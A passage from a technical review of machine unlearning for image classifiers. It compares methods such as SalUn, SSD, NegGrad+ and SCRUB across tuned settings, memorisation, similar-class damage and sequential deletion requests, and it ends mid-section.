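Seven of the 18 methods, including these two, came from a public competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups, then asked entrants to remove the influence of people whose photographs made up about 2% of the training set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* reports that 1,121 teams took part. They submitted code without seeing the photographs or the networks, and each entry had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

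The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared its outputs with those of 512 retrained networks, one deleted image at a time. For each image, they used the most successful of many simple attacks to estimate $\varepsilon$ from the formal definition of unlearning, and halved the points for every 0.5 increase in $\varepsilon$. They then reduced the score in proportion to any loss of retained or test accuracy. During the competition, all 512 runs of an entry started from one original model. For their report, they retested seven of the top eight entries on many original models.

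Nearly all these entries erase first and repair afterwards, usually by training on the retain set. They erase by resetting some layers, adding noise to the weights or pushing the outputs for deleted images towards equal probabilities. Several entries beat NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. The entry with the best forgetting score finished fourth in the competition. It resets 99% of the weights in most layers and also received the largest penalty for lost accuracy.

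Fine-tuning had the worst forgetting score. The fine-tuned model labelled 93.6% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the retrained model. The competition's version of fine-tuning made only one pass through the retain set with a fixed step size, so this result does not necessarily contradict Cadet and colleagues' ranking, which concerns a different amount of fine-tuning.

The organisers tuned the published methods using the competition's score. For NegGrad+ they tried three weightings, and the best was the most cautious, which put 99.999% of the weight on the retain loss. This makes NegGrad+ almost the same as fine-tuning. The competition entries still had an advantage, because entrants had spent weeks improving them against this score.

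Some entries transferred poorly to a second dataset, of handwritten characters. The organisers tried three values for each of three settings per method and found none that worked for the winning entry. Random relabelling, a much older idea, outperformed some of the top entries. The third-placed entry's code had a hard-coded correction for exactly ten classes, which the organisers had to remove. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reports the same problem on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and also had to search for new settings before using the winning entries on CIFAR.

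### Copied settings reverse the ranking

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, using the settings from each method's original paper. One test was to unlearn 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18. The table shows these results beside Cadet and colleagues' tuned results for 4,250 random images. Each cell gives retained, forget and test accuracy.

| Network | Cadet and colleagues, tuned | Li and colleagues, copied settings |
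|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 / 87 / 87 | 100 / 90.1 / 92.9 |
| Convolution Transpose | 100 / 82 / 81 | 66.6 / 68.2 / 65.6 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 100 / 85 / 83 | 88.0 / 87.9 / 84.2 |
| Competition winner | 99 / 86 / 84 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 92.3 |
| SCRUB | 99 / 85 / 85 | 100 / 100 / 93.3 |
| SalUn | 98 / 90 / 84 | 100 / 98.6 / 92.6 |

All five methods get reasonably close to retraining when tuned. With settings copied from the competition, the two methods that lead on indiscernibility do the most damage, and the other three forget almost nothing. Convolution Transpose loses a third of its retained accuracy, probably because settings chosen for the competition's face images allow too little training to repair a CIFAR-10 network. Fisher forgetting also did badly here, cutting retained accuracy from 100% to 61.5%, though it started from a separately trained original model.

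Even copying settings correctly can be hard. Li and colleagues examined 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found that 57% had released code. Fewer than half of those gave full instructions for setting up and running the code.

Copying settings takes little compute but is unreliable, and a model owner has no retrained model to guide a search like Cadet and colleagues'. Such a search is also slow, since 300 trials at fine-tuning's speed on CIFAR-100 would take as long as 58 retrainings.

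The competition's organisers note that one search could serve many later requests if the same settings kept working, but that this requires strong evidence that performance does not change unexpectedly on new forget sets. Cadet and colleagues cannot supply that evidence because they tested only random requests of one size and no repeated deletions. Li and colleagues' results for SSD suggest that the kind of request matters. SSD's test accuracy was 83.8% when the request was a whole CIFAR-10 class, almost the same as the retrained model's 84.2%, but 50.1% when the request was 1,000 random images.

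### A newer comparison on vision transformers

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* reports another change in ranking. Its forget set has 3,000 CIFAR-100 images, drawn equally from the least, moderately and most memorised. The table gives Tug-of-War scores, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining. The TinyViT column is calculated from Cadet and colleagues' rounded accuracies.

| Method | TinyViT, random tenth | ViT-Small, 3,000 images | Swin-Tiny, 3,000 images |
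|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SalUn | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

NegGrad+ moves from last place to first, although its lead over SalUn is well within the margin of error. The gap is clearer when the score uses membership inference instead of forget accuracy. On ViT-Small, NegGrad+ and fine-tuning then both score about 0.84, while SalUn scores 0.69. This agrees with the earlier evidence that SalUn matches accuracy better than it matches confidence.

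The two comparisons use different networks, forget sets and settings, any of which may explain the new order. This benchmark is also not fully independent. Peter Triantafillou, who co-wrote it, helped introduce NegGrad+. He and Kairan Zhao also helped devise the framework behind most of the benchmark's results, which splits the forget set by memorisation and unlearns each part in turn. The scores above are for the methods without that framework.

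### Why method authors' tables look different

When Bai and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10, most existing methods, including fine-tuning and SCRUB, forgot too little. Cadet and colleagues tested nominally the same request and found that fine-tuning and SCRUB forgot slightly too much. These results may both be right, because each team judged forgetting against its own retrained model, and the two models differed by about seven percentage points in test accuracy.

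Results also depend on how much effort goes into the baselines. A team that proposes a method knows which settings make it work, but often runs the others with default settings. This hurts fine-tuning most, because it forgets little in one cautious pass but can forget a lot in a long run with large steps. Teams also choose how to score the methods. Lee and colleagues leave out test accuracy, which favours methods that give up some of it for privacy. In their search, Cadet and colleagues count membership inference heavily, which favours methods that reset many weights.

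### Starting networks and a coding error

Another source of disagreement is testing a method many times on one trained network. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) measured the variation between training seeds that this misses in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. They trained 75 ResNet-18 networks for each dataset, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices in training, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every network. The unlearning requests covered five whole classes of CIFAR-100, five of CIFAR-20 (the same images with 20 coarse labels) and five subclasses.

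If a researcher averages $J$ unlearning runs on each of $I$ trained networks, the variance of the reported mean is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Repeating the unlearning on one network reduces only the variance between runs. For SSD's accuracy on the retained classes, the variance averaged 120 between networks and 40 between runs on the same network, over the whole-class requests. The mean of ten runs on one network therefore has a standard deviation of 11 points, and more runs would hardly reduce it. With one run on each of ten networks, the standard deviation of the mean is 4 points.

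Estimating SSD's retained accuracy to within half a percentage point takes almost 2,000 trained networks on average, though the number differs greatly between classes. Other methods need far fewer, and random relabelling needs about two. Cadet and colleagues' ten original models are therefore enough for a method with consistent results, but could leave an error of several percentage points for one whose results vary widely.

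Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in SSD's published code. The code averages the gradients within each batch and then squares the result, but it should square each image's gradient before averaging. For two images in the same batch with gradients of 1 and −1, the correct importance is 1, but the code gives 0. The result also depends on how the images are shuffled into batches, so a method that should be deterministic gave different results from run to run.

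Correcting the code while keeping the old selection threshold raised the standard deviation of SSD's forget accuracy between trained networks from about 0.3 to 21 points on the whole-class requests. Lanyon and colleagues note that the corrected version needs a new threshold, but they did not search for one. The old threshold probably no longer suits the method because gradients from a single class tend to add up within a batch, while gradients from mixed classes cancel. The original code would then exaggerate how much a weight matters to a deleted class, and a threshold suited to the exaggerated values would select too few weights once the values are correct. Foster and colleagues' published results, including the collapse on the class "baby", came from the original code, so they do not test the formula in their paper.

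## Experiments that vary which data are forgotten

Most of the experiments so far fix the deletion request and compare methods. The opposite design fixes the network and the method and changes only the images to be forgotten. If retained accuracy falls for some requests and not for others, the cause must be the data or how the network represents them. Each request needs its own retrained model because the correct result depends on which images are removed.

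### Overlap between the forget and retain sets

Kairan Zhao and colleagues used this design in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They first varied entanglement, measured in the features that the original network computes just before its final layer. Let $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ be the average features of the retain set, the forget set and all the training images, and let $V_R$ and $V_F$ be the average squared distances of the two sets' features from their own averages. The entanglement score is

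$$ES=\frac{V_R+V_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

The entanglement score is high when both sets are widely spread and their averages are close together. To vary it, the researchers sorted the training images by distance from $\mu$ and formed each forget set from 3,000 consecutive images in a different part of the list. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the low, medium and high sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method had a worse Tug-of-War score on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones.

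SalUn and random relabelling did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a deleted and a retained image have nearly the same features, training the network to classify the deleted one as a ship makes it classify the retained one as a ship too.

These scores cover only part of the possible range. Under the formula, a random forget set of 3,000 images out of 50,000 would score around 13,000, because its average differs from the retain set's only by chance. Even the "high" set was therefore easier to tell apart from the retained data than a random set would be. Sorting by distance may also change how typical the images are, so overlap may not be the only cause of the difference.

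### Memorised images

The second factor was memorisation. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that a network trained on the same data without that image does so. If the two probabilities are 98% and 30%, the score is 0.68. An ordinary photograph of a truck scores close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues compared the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. For most methods, the result was further from retraining when the images were more memorised. Much of this follows from the definition. The original model labels nearly all its training images correctly, so if the owner does nothing, forget accuracy is too high by roughly the average memorisation score. That is about 2 points for a set averaging 0.02 and 80 points for a set averaging 0.8. (The match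 is only rough because the score removes one image at a time.)

SalUn and random relabelling showed the opposite trend. They lower accuracy on all deleted images, which matches the retrained model's behaviour on memorised images but not on typical ones, which it still recognises. Memorised images are therefore harder to unlearn for methods that tend to under-forget and easier for methods that tend to over-forget.

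The RUM framework splits a mixed forget request into groups by how strongly the model has memorised the examples, then unlearns one group at a time, starting with the least memorised. The researchers tested it on 3,000 images in three equal groups, with random groups as a control. The table gives Tug-of-War scores.

| Data | Method | All at once | Random groups | Memorisation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
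| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| | NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| | SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| | NegGrad+ | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| | SalUn | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Unlearning in three rounds usually made the result worse when the groups were random, so the benefit comes from grouping similar cases. The order of the groups may also help. SalUn over-forgets the typical images in the first round, and later rounds restore much of the lost accuracy.

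The best CIFAR-10 score, 0.965, came from doing nothing about the least memorised group, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised one. Zhao and colleagues picked that combination from their earlier results on CIFAR-10, so it may do less well on other datasets. Calculating exact memorisation scores requires training many networks, but a substitute based on the network's confidence needs less computation and gave similar gains.

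### Forgetting only the uncertain images

A related method leaves most of the forget set alone. Yoo, Han and colleagues, in *PeriUn* (2026), compared original and retrained models on random forget sets. The images that the retrained model got wrong were mostly ones on which the original model had been less confident, near the boundaries between classes. PeriUn therefore ranks the deleted images by the original model's confidence and passes only the least confident fraction, $\alpha$, to an existing unlearning method. Yoo and colleagues tested it with SalUn on 3,000 random images:

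| Data and network | Forget accuracy: retrained | SalUn | With PeriUn | ToW: SalUn | With PeriUn | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 62.9 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.5 |

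In every row, the best $\alpha$ is the smallest tested value above the share of deleted images that the retrained model misclassifies. On CIFAR-100, for example, this share is 24% and the best $\alpha$ is 0.3. A model owner could estimate this share from the error rate on held-out images. PeriUn seems to work largely by limiting how many images SalUn can make the model misclassify.

The benefit depends on what the unlearning method usually gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, PeriUn raised the ToW score of plain random relabelling from 0.59 to 0.96, but it made almost no difference to gradient ascent, which had barely changed the network in the first place.

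Leaving confident images alone is harder to justify when the goal is privacy. A correct label after retraining shows that the network can classify the image without training on it, but the image may still have influenced the original weights. On CIFAR-100, a membership test classed 46% of the deleted images as unseen after retraining, 92% after SalUn and 34% after SalUn with PeriUn. By this measure, SalUn alone forgot far more than retraining did, and SalUn with PeriUn forgot somewhat less.

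### Whether memorisation makes forgetting easier

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* concludes that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier, which seems to contradict these experiments. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also takes the opposite view, arguing that networks often learn highly memorised images late in training, so unlearning them may take more steps and do more harm to retained performance.

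The two papers disagree mostly about what "memorisation" and "easier" mean. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* uses memorisation to describe a whole training run on noisy images, and counts unlearning as easier when the network leaves the old minimum and the forget loss rises. Zhao and colleagues define memorisation for each image, and count unlearning as easier when the resulting model is closer to the retrained one.

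A small calculation shows how both claims can hold. Suppose that one adjustable score $z$ determines the probability of an image's correct label, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gradient ascent in very small steps then takes time

$$t=z_0-z_1+e^{z_0}-e^{z_1}$$

to lower the score from $z_0$ to $z_1$.

| Image | Original $p$ | Retrained $p$ | Gap before unlearning | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
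| Typical | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 68 |
| Memorised | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 24 |

The memorised image starts much further from its target than the typical one, but its gradient is initially five times as large, so its loss rises faster and reaches the target sooner. If ascent stops after 10 units of time, the remaining gap is 0.81 for the memorised image and 0.02 for the typical one. Continuing to 68 units would bring the typical image to its target but raise the memorised image's loss to about 46. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly links memorisation to larger gradients in real networks and argues that a uniform update suits neither images near class boundaries nor ordinary ones.

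The calculation leaves out shared features, which cause the damage to retained images. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are more relevant to an owner who wants to match the retrained model. They show that memorised images need more correction and that the best unlearning method depends on the image.

### Aquarium fish and the other fish

The experiments above average over the whole retain set. Cheng and colleagues split it in two to look for damage to related classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then made the network unlearn the aquarium fish class. The other four classes labelled "fish" formed the adjacent retain set, and the remaining 95 classes formed the remote one. In the table below, DELETE is a method based on distillation.

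| Network | Deleted fish | Other fish, test | Remote classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 38.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| SSD | 37.4 | 39.3 | 67.2 |
| MUNBa | 33.8 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE almost completely lost the ability to recognise the other fish. But only four of the 99 retained classes are fish, so its average test accuracy over all 99 is still about 79%, compared with 70% for SalUn. A forget accuracy close to the retrained model's doesn't rule out this kind of damage either. SSD came within a point of the retrained model on the deleted fish but was 45 points worse on the other fish.

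The method that Cheng and colleagues propose works in two stages. The first raises the loss on the deleted fish, $L_F$, and tries to hold the loss on the remote classes, $L_{\text{rem}}$, at its original value, $L_0$. It minimises

$$-L_F+\lambda(L_{\text{rem}}-L_0)+\frac{\mu}{2}(L_{\text{rem}}-L_0)^2$$

After each step, $\lambda$ changes by $\mu(L_{\text{rem}}-L_0)$, so the penalty grows when the loss on the remote classes exceeds $L_0$. The method also caps the loss on each deleted image at 10 so that the ascent doesn't continue indefinitely. This stage doesn't take the other fish into account, and accuracy on their training images falls to 0.1%.

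The second stage trains on the other fish to bring them back. It removes from every step the parts that would, to first order, change the loss on the deleted fish or on the remote classes. Keeping the average forget loss constant is not enough, though. If two deleted images both have a loss of 5, the losses could become 0.1 and 9.9 without changing the average, and the network would recognise the first image again. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the forget losses before and after the change, as $a_i$ and $b_i$, and also restrict the Wasserstein distance between them:

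$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In the two-image example this distance is 4.9. Without this restriction, accuracy on the deleted fish rose from zero to 18.9%.

Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible forget accuracy. By that standard, that result is a failure and the full method is clearly the best in the table. For a privacy request, the target is 38.4%, and the full method over-forgets badly. The version without the distance restriction is closer to the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted fish, and also on the other fish, where its test accuracy is 87.0%.

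The method depends on identifying which retained images are vulnerable. Coarse labels identify them here, and Cheng and colleagues also found neighbours automatically by comparing features. Moving 20% of the adjacent images into the remote set, or the reverse, changed test accuracy by about three points at most. Unlearning took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

### Deleted and retained couches

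In the fish experiment, methods had to forget a whole subclass. Dolgova and Stich deleted only some of the couch images in CIFAR-100, so a method had to treat very similar images differently. They used ResNet-56 and averaged results over five runs. The table shows the results of deleting 250 of the 500 couch images. The average gap combines the gaps in forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership score.

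| Network | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches | All retained images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 21.2 |
| SalUn | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 94.3 | 10.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 | 2.4 |

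After gradient ascent, accuracy was almost the same on the deleted couches as on the retained ones. The network had become less accurate on couches in general without specifically forgetting the deleted ones. Overall retained accuracy barely reflects this kind of damage because the retained couches are only 0.5% of the retain set. Even the 25-point loss on them after influence unlearning lowers it by only about an eighth of a point.

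The problem was worse when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches. Influence unlearning had an average gap of just 2.9 points, but it labelled only 17.6% of the 50 remaining couches correctly, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

They also grouped retained and test images by the similarity of their features to those of the deleted couches. For the existing methods, the difference from the retrained model was largest among the most similar images. A proof for linear regression suggests why. After gradient ascent on a single example $x_F$, the extra squared error on a retained example $x$ is, to leading order, proportional to

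$$(x\cdot x_F)^2$$

If all examples have length 1, the damage to an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one is 16 times the damage to an example with a similarity of 0.2.

Training on the retain set may also leave some of the damage unrepaired. For a logistic model with enough parameters to fit all its data, Dolgova and Stich prove that random relabelling combined with training on every retained example can produce a model that matches a retrained one on those examples but differs from it on new examples that resemble the deleted data. The random labels partly cause this difference because they train the model on false information about such data.

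Their remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, replaces the random labels with a cheap estimate of what a retrained network would predict:

1. Average the original network's features over the deleted couches and find the 1,000 retained images with the most similar features.
2. Train a small network, ResNet-8, from scratch on those images with their true labels.
3. Use its three highest probabilities for each deleted couch, rescaled to add up to 1, as that image's new label.
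4. Train the original network on the retain set and on the deleted couches with their new labels.

The small network never trained on the deleted couch images, and it labelled 47.9% of them correctly, almost the same as the retrained model. When it trained on 1,000 random retained images instead, it recognised only 0.3% of the couches, and the final network over-forgot them by 27 points. A teacher that took the original network's features as input recognised 98.5% of the couches, because those features already reflected training on the deleted images.

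The method took 227 seconds, about a seventh as long as retraining. It came closest to the retrained model overall, though it still lost 6.6 points on test couches. When it had to forget 90% of the couches, its accuracy on the retained couches was only 75.6%, much higher than with influence unlearning but still 23 points too low.

### Similar images after a random request

Unlearning does not always reduce accuracy most on the retained images that resemble the forgotten ones. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) deleted 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18. They matched each deleted image to the most similar retained image of the same class, which gave 4,575 different images. They started from DEL, a method that resets the weights that matter most to the forget set and then trains them on the retain set. After DEL,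 accuracy was 0.31 points below the retrained model's on the similar images and 0.49 points below it on the whole retain set.

In their own version, Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues subtract each weight's importance to the retain set from its importance to the forget set before choosing which weights to reset. The best variant reduced the shortfall on similar images to 0.04 points, a change from about 14 misclassified images to 2, but they give no margin of error. The shortfall in test accuracy fell more, from 2.58 points to 0.64. Another variant, which divided one importance by the other, did almost no damage but under-forgot by nearly four points.

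Similarity probably mattered so little because of two features of the experiment. A random request leaves thousands of images of every class, so the network can easily relearn what it needs. DEL's last step also trains the network on the same images that the researchers then used to look for damage. Dolgova and Stich's proof concerns relabelling, but it suggests that a fairer check would use test images that resemble the deleted ones.

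### Limits of single-class experiments

The fish and couch experiments cannot separate the effect of similar features from that of a shared label. A network trained on coarse labels has one output for all fish, so suppressing that output harms every fish class, even if their features overlap very little. An experiment on handwritten digits avoids this problem because each digit has its own label. When Dolgova and Stich deleted all the nines, the digits with features closest to nines lost the most accuracy. Nobody knows whether the effect is equally strong for photographs with different labels.

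A single class is also weak evidence of the typical amount of damage. Cheng and colleagues picked aquarium fish by alphabetical order, and SSD's very different results on "baby" and "lamp" show that the choice of class can greatly affect the outcome. Dolgova and Stich found the same general pattern for couches and five other classes, including apples, hamsters and sharks, so couches are unlikely to be a special case.

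The results also depend on the network. In the ResNet-18 experiment on aquarium fish, SCRUB reduced test accuracy on the other fish to 54.8%. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the request on a vision transformer, SCRUB kept that accuracy at 89.6%, within a tenth of a point of their own method, and still reduced accuracy on the deleted fish to 1.9%. How methods rank on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on another.

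Real requests may also include more than one class. A person's photographs could show couches, pets and streets, and their average features might resemble none of them. Local Teacher Distillation would then select poor neighbours. Dolgova and Stich suggest clustering the deleted images or training several teachers, but have not tested either on such requests. Measuring how damage grows with similarity would require many classes and mixed requests, with the number of deleted images and their memorisation held constant.

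## Experiments with repeated deletion requests

An owner who has deleted one person's photographs from a model will probably have to delete someone else's later. Unless the owner retrains the model each time, every new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Over a series of requests, accuracy on the retained data can fall, new deletions can fail, and forgotten data can become recognisable again. These failures need separate measurements because a method can avoid one and still show another.

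Erosion can become serious even if each request does little harm. If every request removes a fraction $\ell$ of the accuracy that is left, then after $t$ requests

$$a_t=a_0(1-\ell)^t$$

If a network starts at 76% accuracy and loses 2% of its current accuracy with each request, its accuracy falls to 74.5% after one request and 50.7% after 20. A test of a single request would show a drop of only 1.5 points. Real losses vary, since later training may repair some damage and accumulated edits may make the next one more harmful.

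The correct result also changes with each request. Deleting whole classes usually makes the remaining task easier, so the retrained model's accuracy rises. If random images are deleted instead, the retrained model has less training data, and its accuracy on the deleted images slowly falls. A full evaluation therefore needs a new retrained model after every request, but this takes so much compute that some studies skip the retraining.

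### Three requests in a row

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and made it forget nine classes in three requests of three classes each. They repeated this with three different selections of classes. They tuned each method on the first request and kept its settings for the other two. SAFER is their own method. All figures below are test accuracies.

| Method | Retained classes, after request 1 | Retained classes, after request 3 | Classes in request 3 | Classes in requests 1 and 2, after request 3 |
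|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 76.6 | 77.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | 68.5 | 37.9 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| SalUn | 72.0 | 71.6 | 0.9 | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 72.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 77.2 | 78.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.3 | 64.7 | 18.6 | 65.4 |
| SAFER | 75.7 | 77.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

SSD suffered mainly from erosion, and its final accuracy on the retained classes had a standard deviation of 30 points across the three selections. On a dataset of faces from 100 people, its retained accuracy fell from 85.5% after the first request to 2.0% after the third. With SalUn, retained accuracy stayed almost constant and the network forgot each new group of classes, but it again recognised 17% of the images from earlier requests. With fine-tuning and SCRUB, later deletions seemed to work less well. Between the first and third requests, accuracy on the newest classes rose from 0% to 8.8% with fine-tuning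 and from 1.3% to 7.6% with SCRUB. This evidence is weak because the standard deviations over three runs were 11 and 6 points, respectively.

Park and colleagues summarise erosion as the average drop in retained accuracy from one request to the next. The intermediate values cancel, so for three requests the average is $(a_1-a_3)/2$, where $a_i$ is the retained accuracy after request $i$. The average therefore does not show that fine-tuning's retained accuracy fell by eight points after the second request and then partly recovered.

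Random labels may explain why previously deleted classes came back after SalUn. If SalUn draws labels from all 100 classes, some images in the third request get the label of a class that the owner deleted in the first. Training on those labels raises the network's output for that class again.

SAFER avoids this by drawing its targets only from the retained classes. It gives each image in the current request a random mix of probabilities over those classes and zero for every deleted class, including the ones from earlier requests. The aim is to make the margin

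$$\ell_y-\max_{k\ne y}\ell_k$$

negative, where $\ell_y$ is the network's raw score for the original label and $\ell_k$ is its score for label $k$. Some other label then always wins. To protect the retained classes, SAFER adds a small encoder and decoder that reconstruct each image's features, with penalties meant to keep each class compact and the classes apart.

An ablation on CIFAR-100 suggests that the targets matter most. The table gives Tug-of-War scores after each request.

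| Parts of SAFER in use | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact classes | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Compact and separate classes | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Both, plus targets for deleted images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Separating the classes helped at first but made the score slightly worse after the third request. The ablation doesn't test the targets alone, so the other parts may not be necessary.

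The targets suit requests for whole classes. In another test, the network sorted faces into age groups and each request removed 20 people. Those people's age groups remained in use, so SAFER could not rule out any label. ToW fell from 0.96 to 0.81 over three requests. The network then labelled 78.7% of the previously deleted photographs correctly, compared with 66.8% after retraining. In an extension to five requests, ToW stayed above 0.8.

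### Plasticity collapse over longer sequences

Shi and colleagues tested much longer sequences, some with at least 60 requests. They used a VGG-16 network on Tiny-ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Each request removed either a random 1% of the training data or one whole class. For comparison, they applied each method to the same forget sets one at a time, starting from the original network each time.

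| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, random | Tiny-ImageNet, classes | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New requests fail | New requests fail | Excluded: accuracy erodes | Excluded: weak from the start |
| NegGrad+ | New requests fail | New requests fail | Excluded: accuracy erodes | New requests fail |
| Random relabelling | New requests fail | Old data return | New requests fail | Old data return |
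| SalUn | New requests fail | Old data return | New requests fail | Old data return |
| MUNBa | New requests fail | Both | Excluded: weak from the start | Excluded: weak from the start |

The exclusions follow from the definition of plasticity collapse, which requires overall accuracy to hold steady and the method to work on a single request. But they remove half of the CIFAR-100 cases, so the claim that plasticity collapse is universal goes further than the evidence. A network that loses its general accuracy is no better for its owner than one that stops forgetting.

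With random requests on Tiny-ImageNet, forget accuracy on the last request averaged about 33.2% above the single-request baseline, and NegGrad+ did worst. Shi and colleagues do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the baseline were 60%, a relative increase would give 80%, and a percentage-point increase would give 93%.

The experiments count lower forget accuracy as better, even for random requests, and include no retrained models. If a method over-forgets when applied once, a moderate rise in forget accuracy over the sequence could bring it closer to the result of retraining. The experiments show that the same method has a different effect late in a sequence than when applied once, but they don't show how far either result is from retraining.

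The return of forgotten data is easier to interpret when whole classes are deleted, because the target accuracy on them is close to zero. With SalUn on Tiny-ImageNet, most of the classes from requests 35 to 60 later became recognisable again, although each had been well forgotten at the time of its request. Random relabelling had the same problem, which fits the explanation that new random labels can revive old classes. The record of which classes returned comes from a single random seed.

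The formal description of the experiment excludes only the current forget set from the retain set, so the retain set could in principle contain data from earlier requests. Training on those data again would by itself make them recognisable. The definition of plasticity collapse rules out this overlap, and the experiments presumably did too.

### From growing weights to failed requests

Shi and colleagues attribute both failures to directions in weight space that many requests share. Their analysis begins with a linear model and squared loss. One step of descent-ascent for request $t$ is then

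$$\theta_t=A_t\theta_{t-1}-c_t,\qquad A_t=I+M_{F,t}-\lambda M_{R,t}$$

The matrices $M_{F,t}$ and $M_{R,t}$ are the curvatures of the forget and retain losses multiplied by the step size, and $c_t$ depends on the labels. The operators multiply across requests, so after $t$ requests the starting weights contribute $A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_1\theta_0$ to the result.

Suppose that a set of directions $W$ is common to all the requests, in the sense that no operator moves a vector out of it. Suppose also that along every direction in $W$, the forget curvature exceeds $\lambda$ times the retain curvature by at least $r$. Each operator then stretches a vector $w$ in $W$ by a factor of at least $1+r$, which gives

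$$\|A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_1w\|\ge(1+r)^t\|w\|$$

With $r=0.05$, the growth is at least 2.7-fold after 20 requests and 130-fold after 100. The same bound holds for a neural network under squared loss as long as a first-order approximation around its starting weights remains accurate.

The proof ends there, and Shi and colleagues infer the two failures from the experiments. The networks remained usable, so their weights cannot have grown like this, and Shi and colleagues conclude that something must have counteracted the growth. Smaller updates along the shared directions would make new requests fail, and later updates in the opposite direction would undo earlier forgetting.

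But nothing in the equations makes the updates shrink. The operators depend only on the data and the step size, so they do not change as the weights grow. In one dimension, if every request has the forget loss $\tfrac12h(\theta-a)^2$, each ascent step multiplies the distance from $a$ by $1+\eta h$. At $\eta h=0.05$, the distance and the size of the update both double about every 14 requests. The theorem therefore describes runaway growth, much like single-request divergence, whereas the updates measured in the experiments shrank.

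Its main condition is also doubtful for random requests, because deleted and retained images then come from the same source and should have nearly equal curvature. The forget term would then exceed $\lambda$ times the retain term only if $\lambda$ were below 1, but NegGrad+ at $\beta=0.9$ has a $\lambda$ of 9. New requests also failed with fine-tuning, which has no ascent term, so its operator $I-M_R$ never stretches any vector at an ordinary step size.

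Extra training on the retain set would be a simpler explanation for that result. The images in request 50 belong to the retain set during the first 49 requests, and fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and MUNBa all train on that set. By the time their deletion is requested, the network has trained on these images for many extra passes and fits them more closely. They should then be harder to forget, and the gradients on the retained images should be smaller. Forget accuracy could therefore rise and the updates could shrink without any shared direction. A control experiment could test this by repeating the training on the retain set without deleting anything, then making a single request.

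### Measuring the shared direction

To look for the mechanism in real networks, Shi and colleagues recorded the change in weights for each request, $u_t=\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}$. They stacked all the changes in one matrix and took the direction $q$ that accounts for most of their combined squared length. Two numbers then describe each request:

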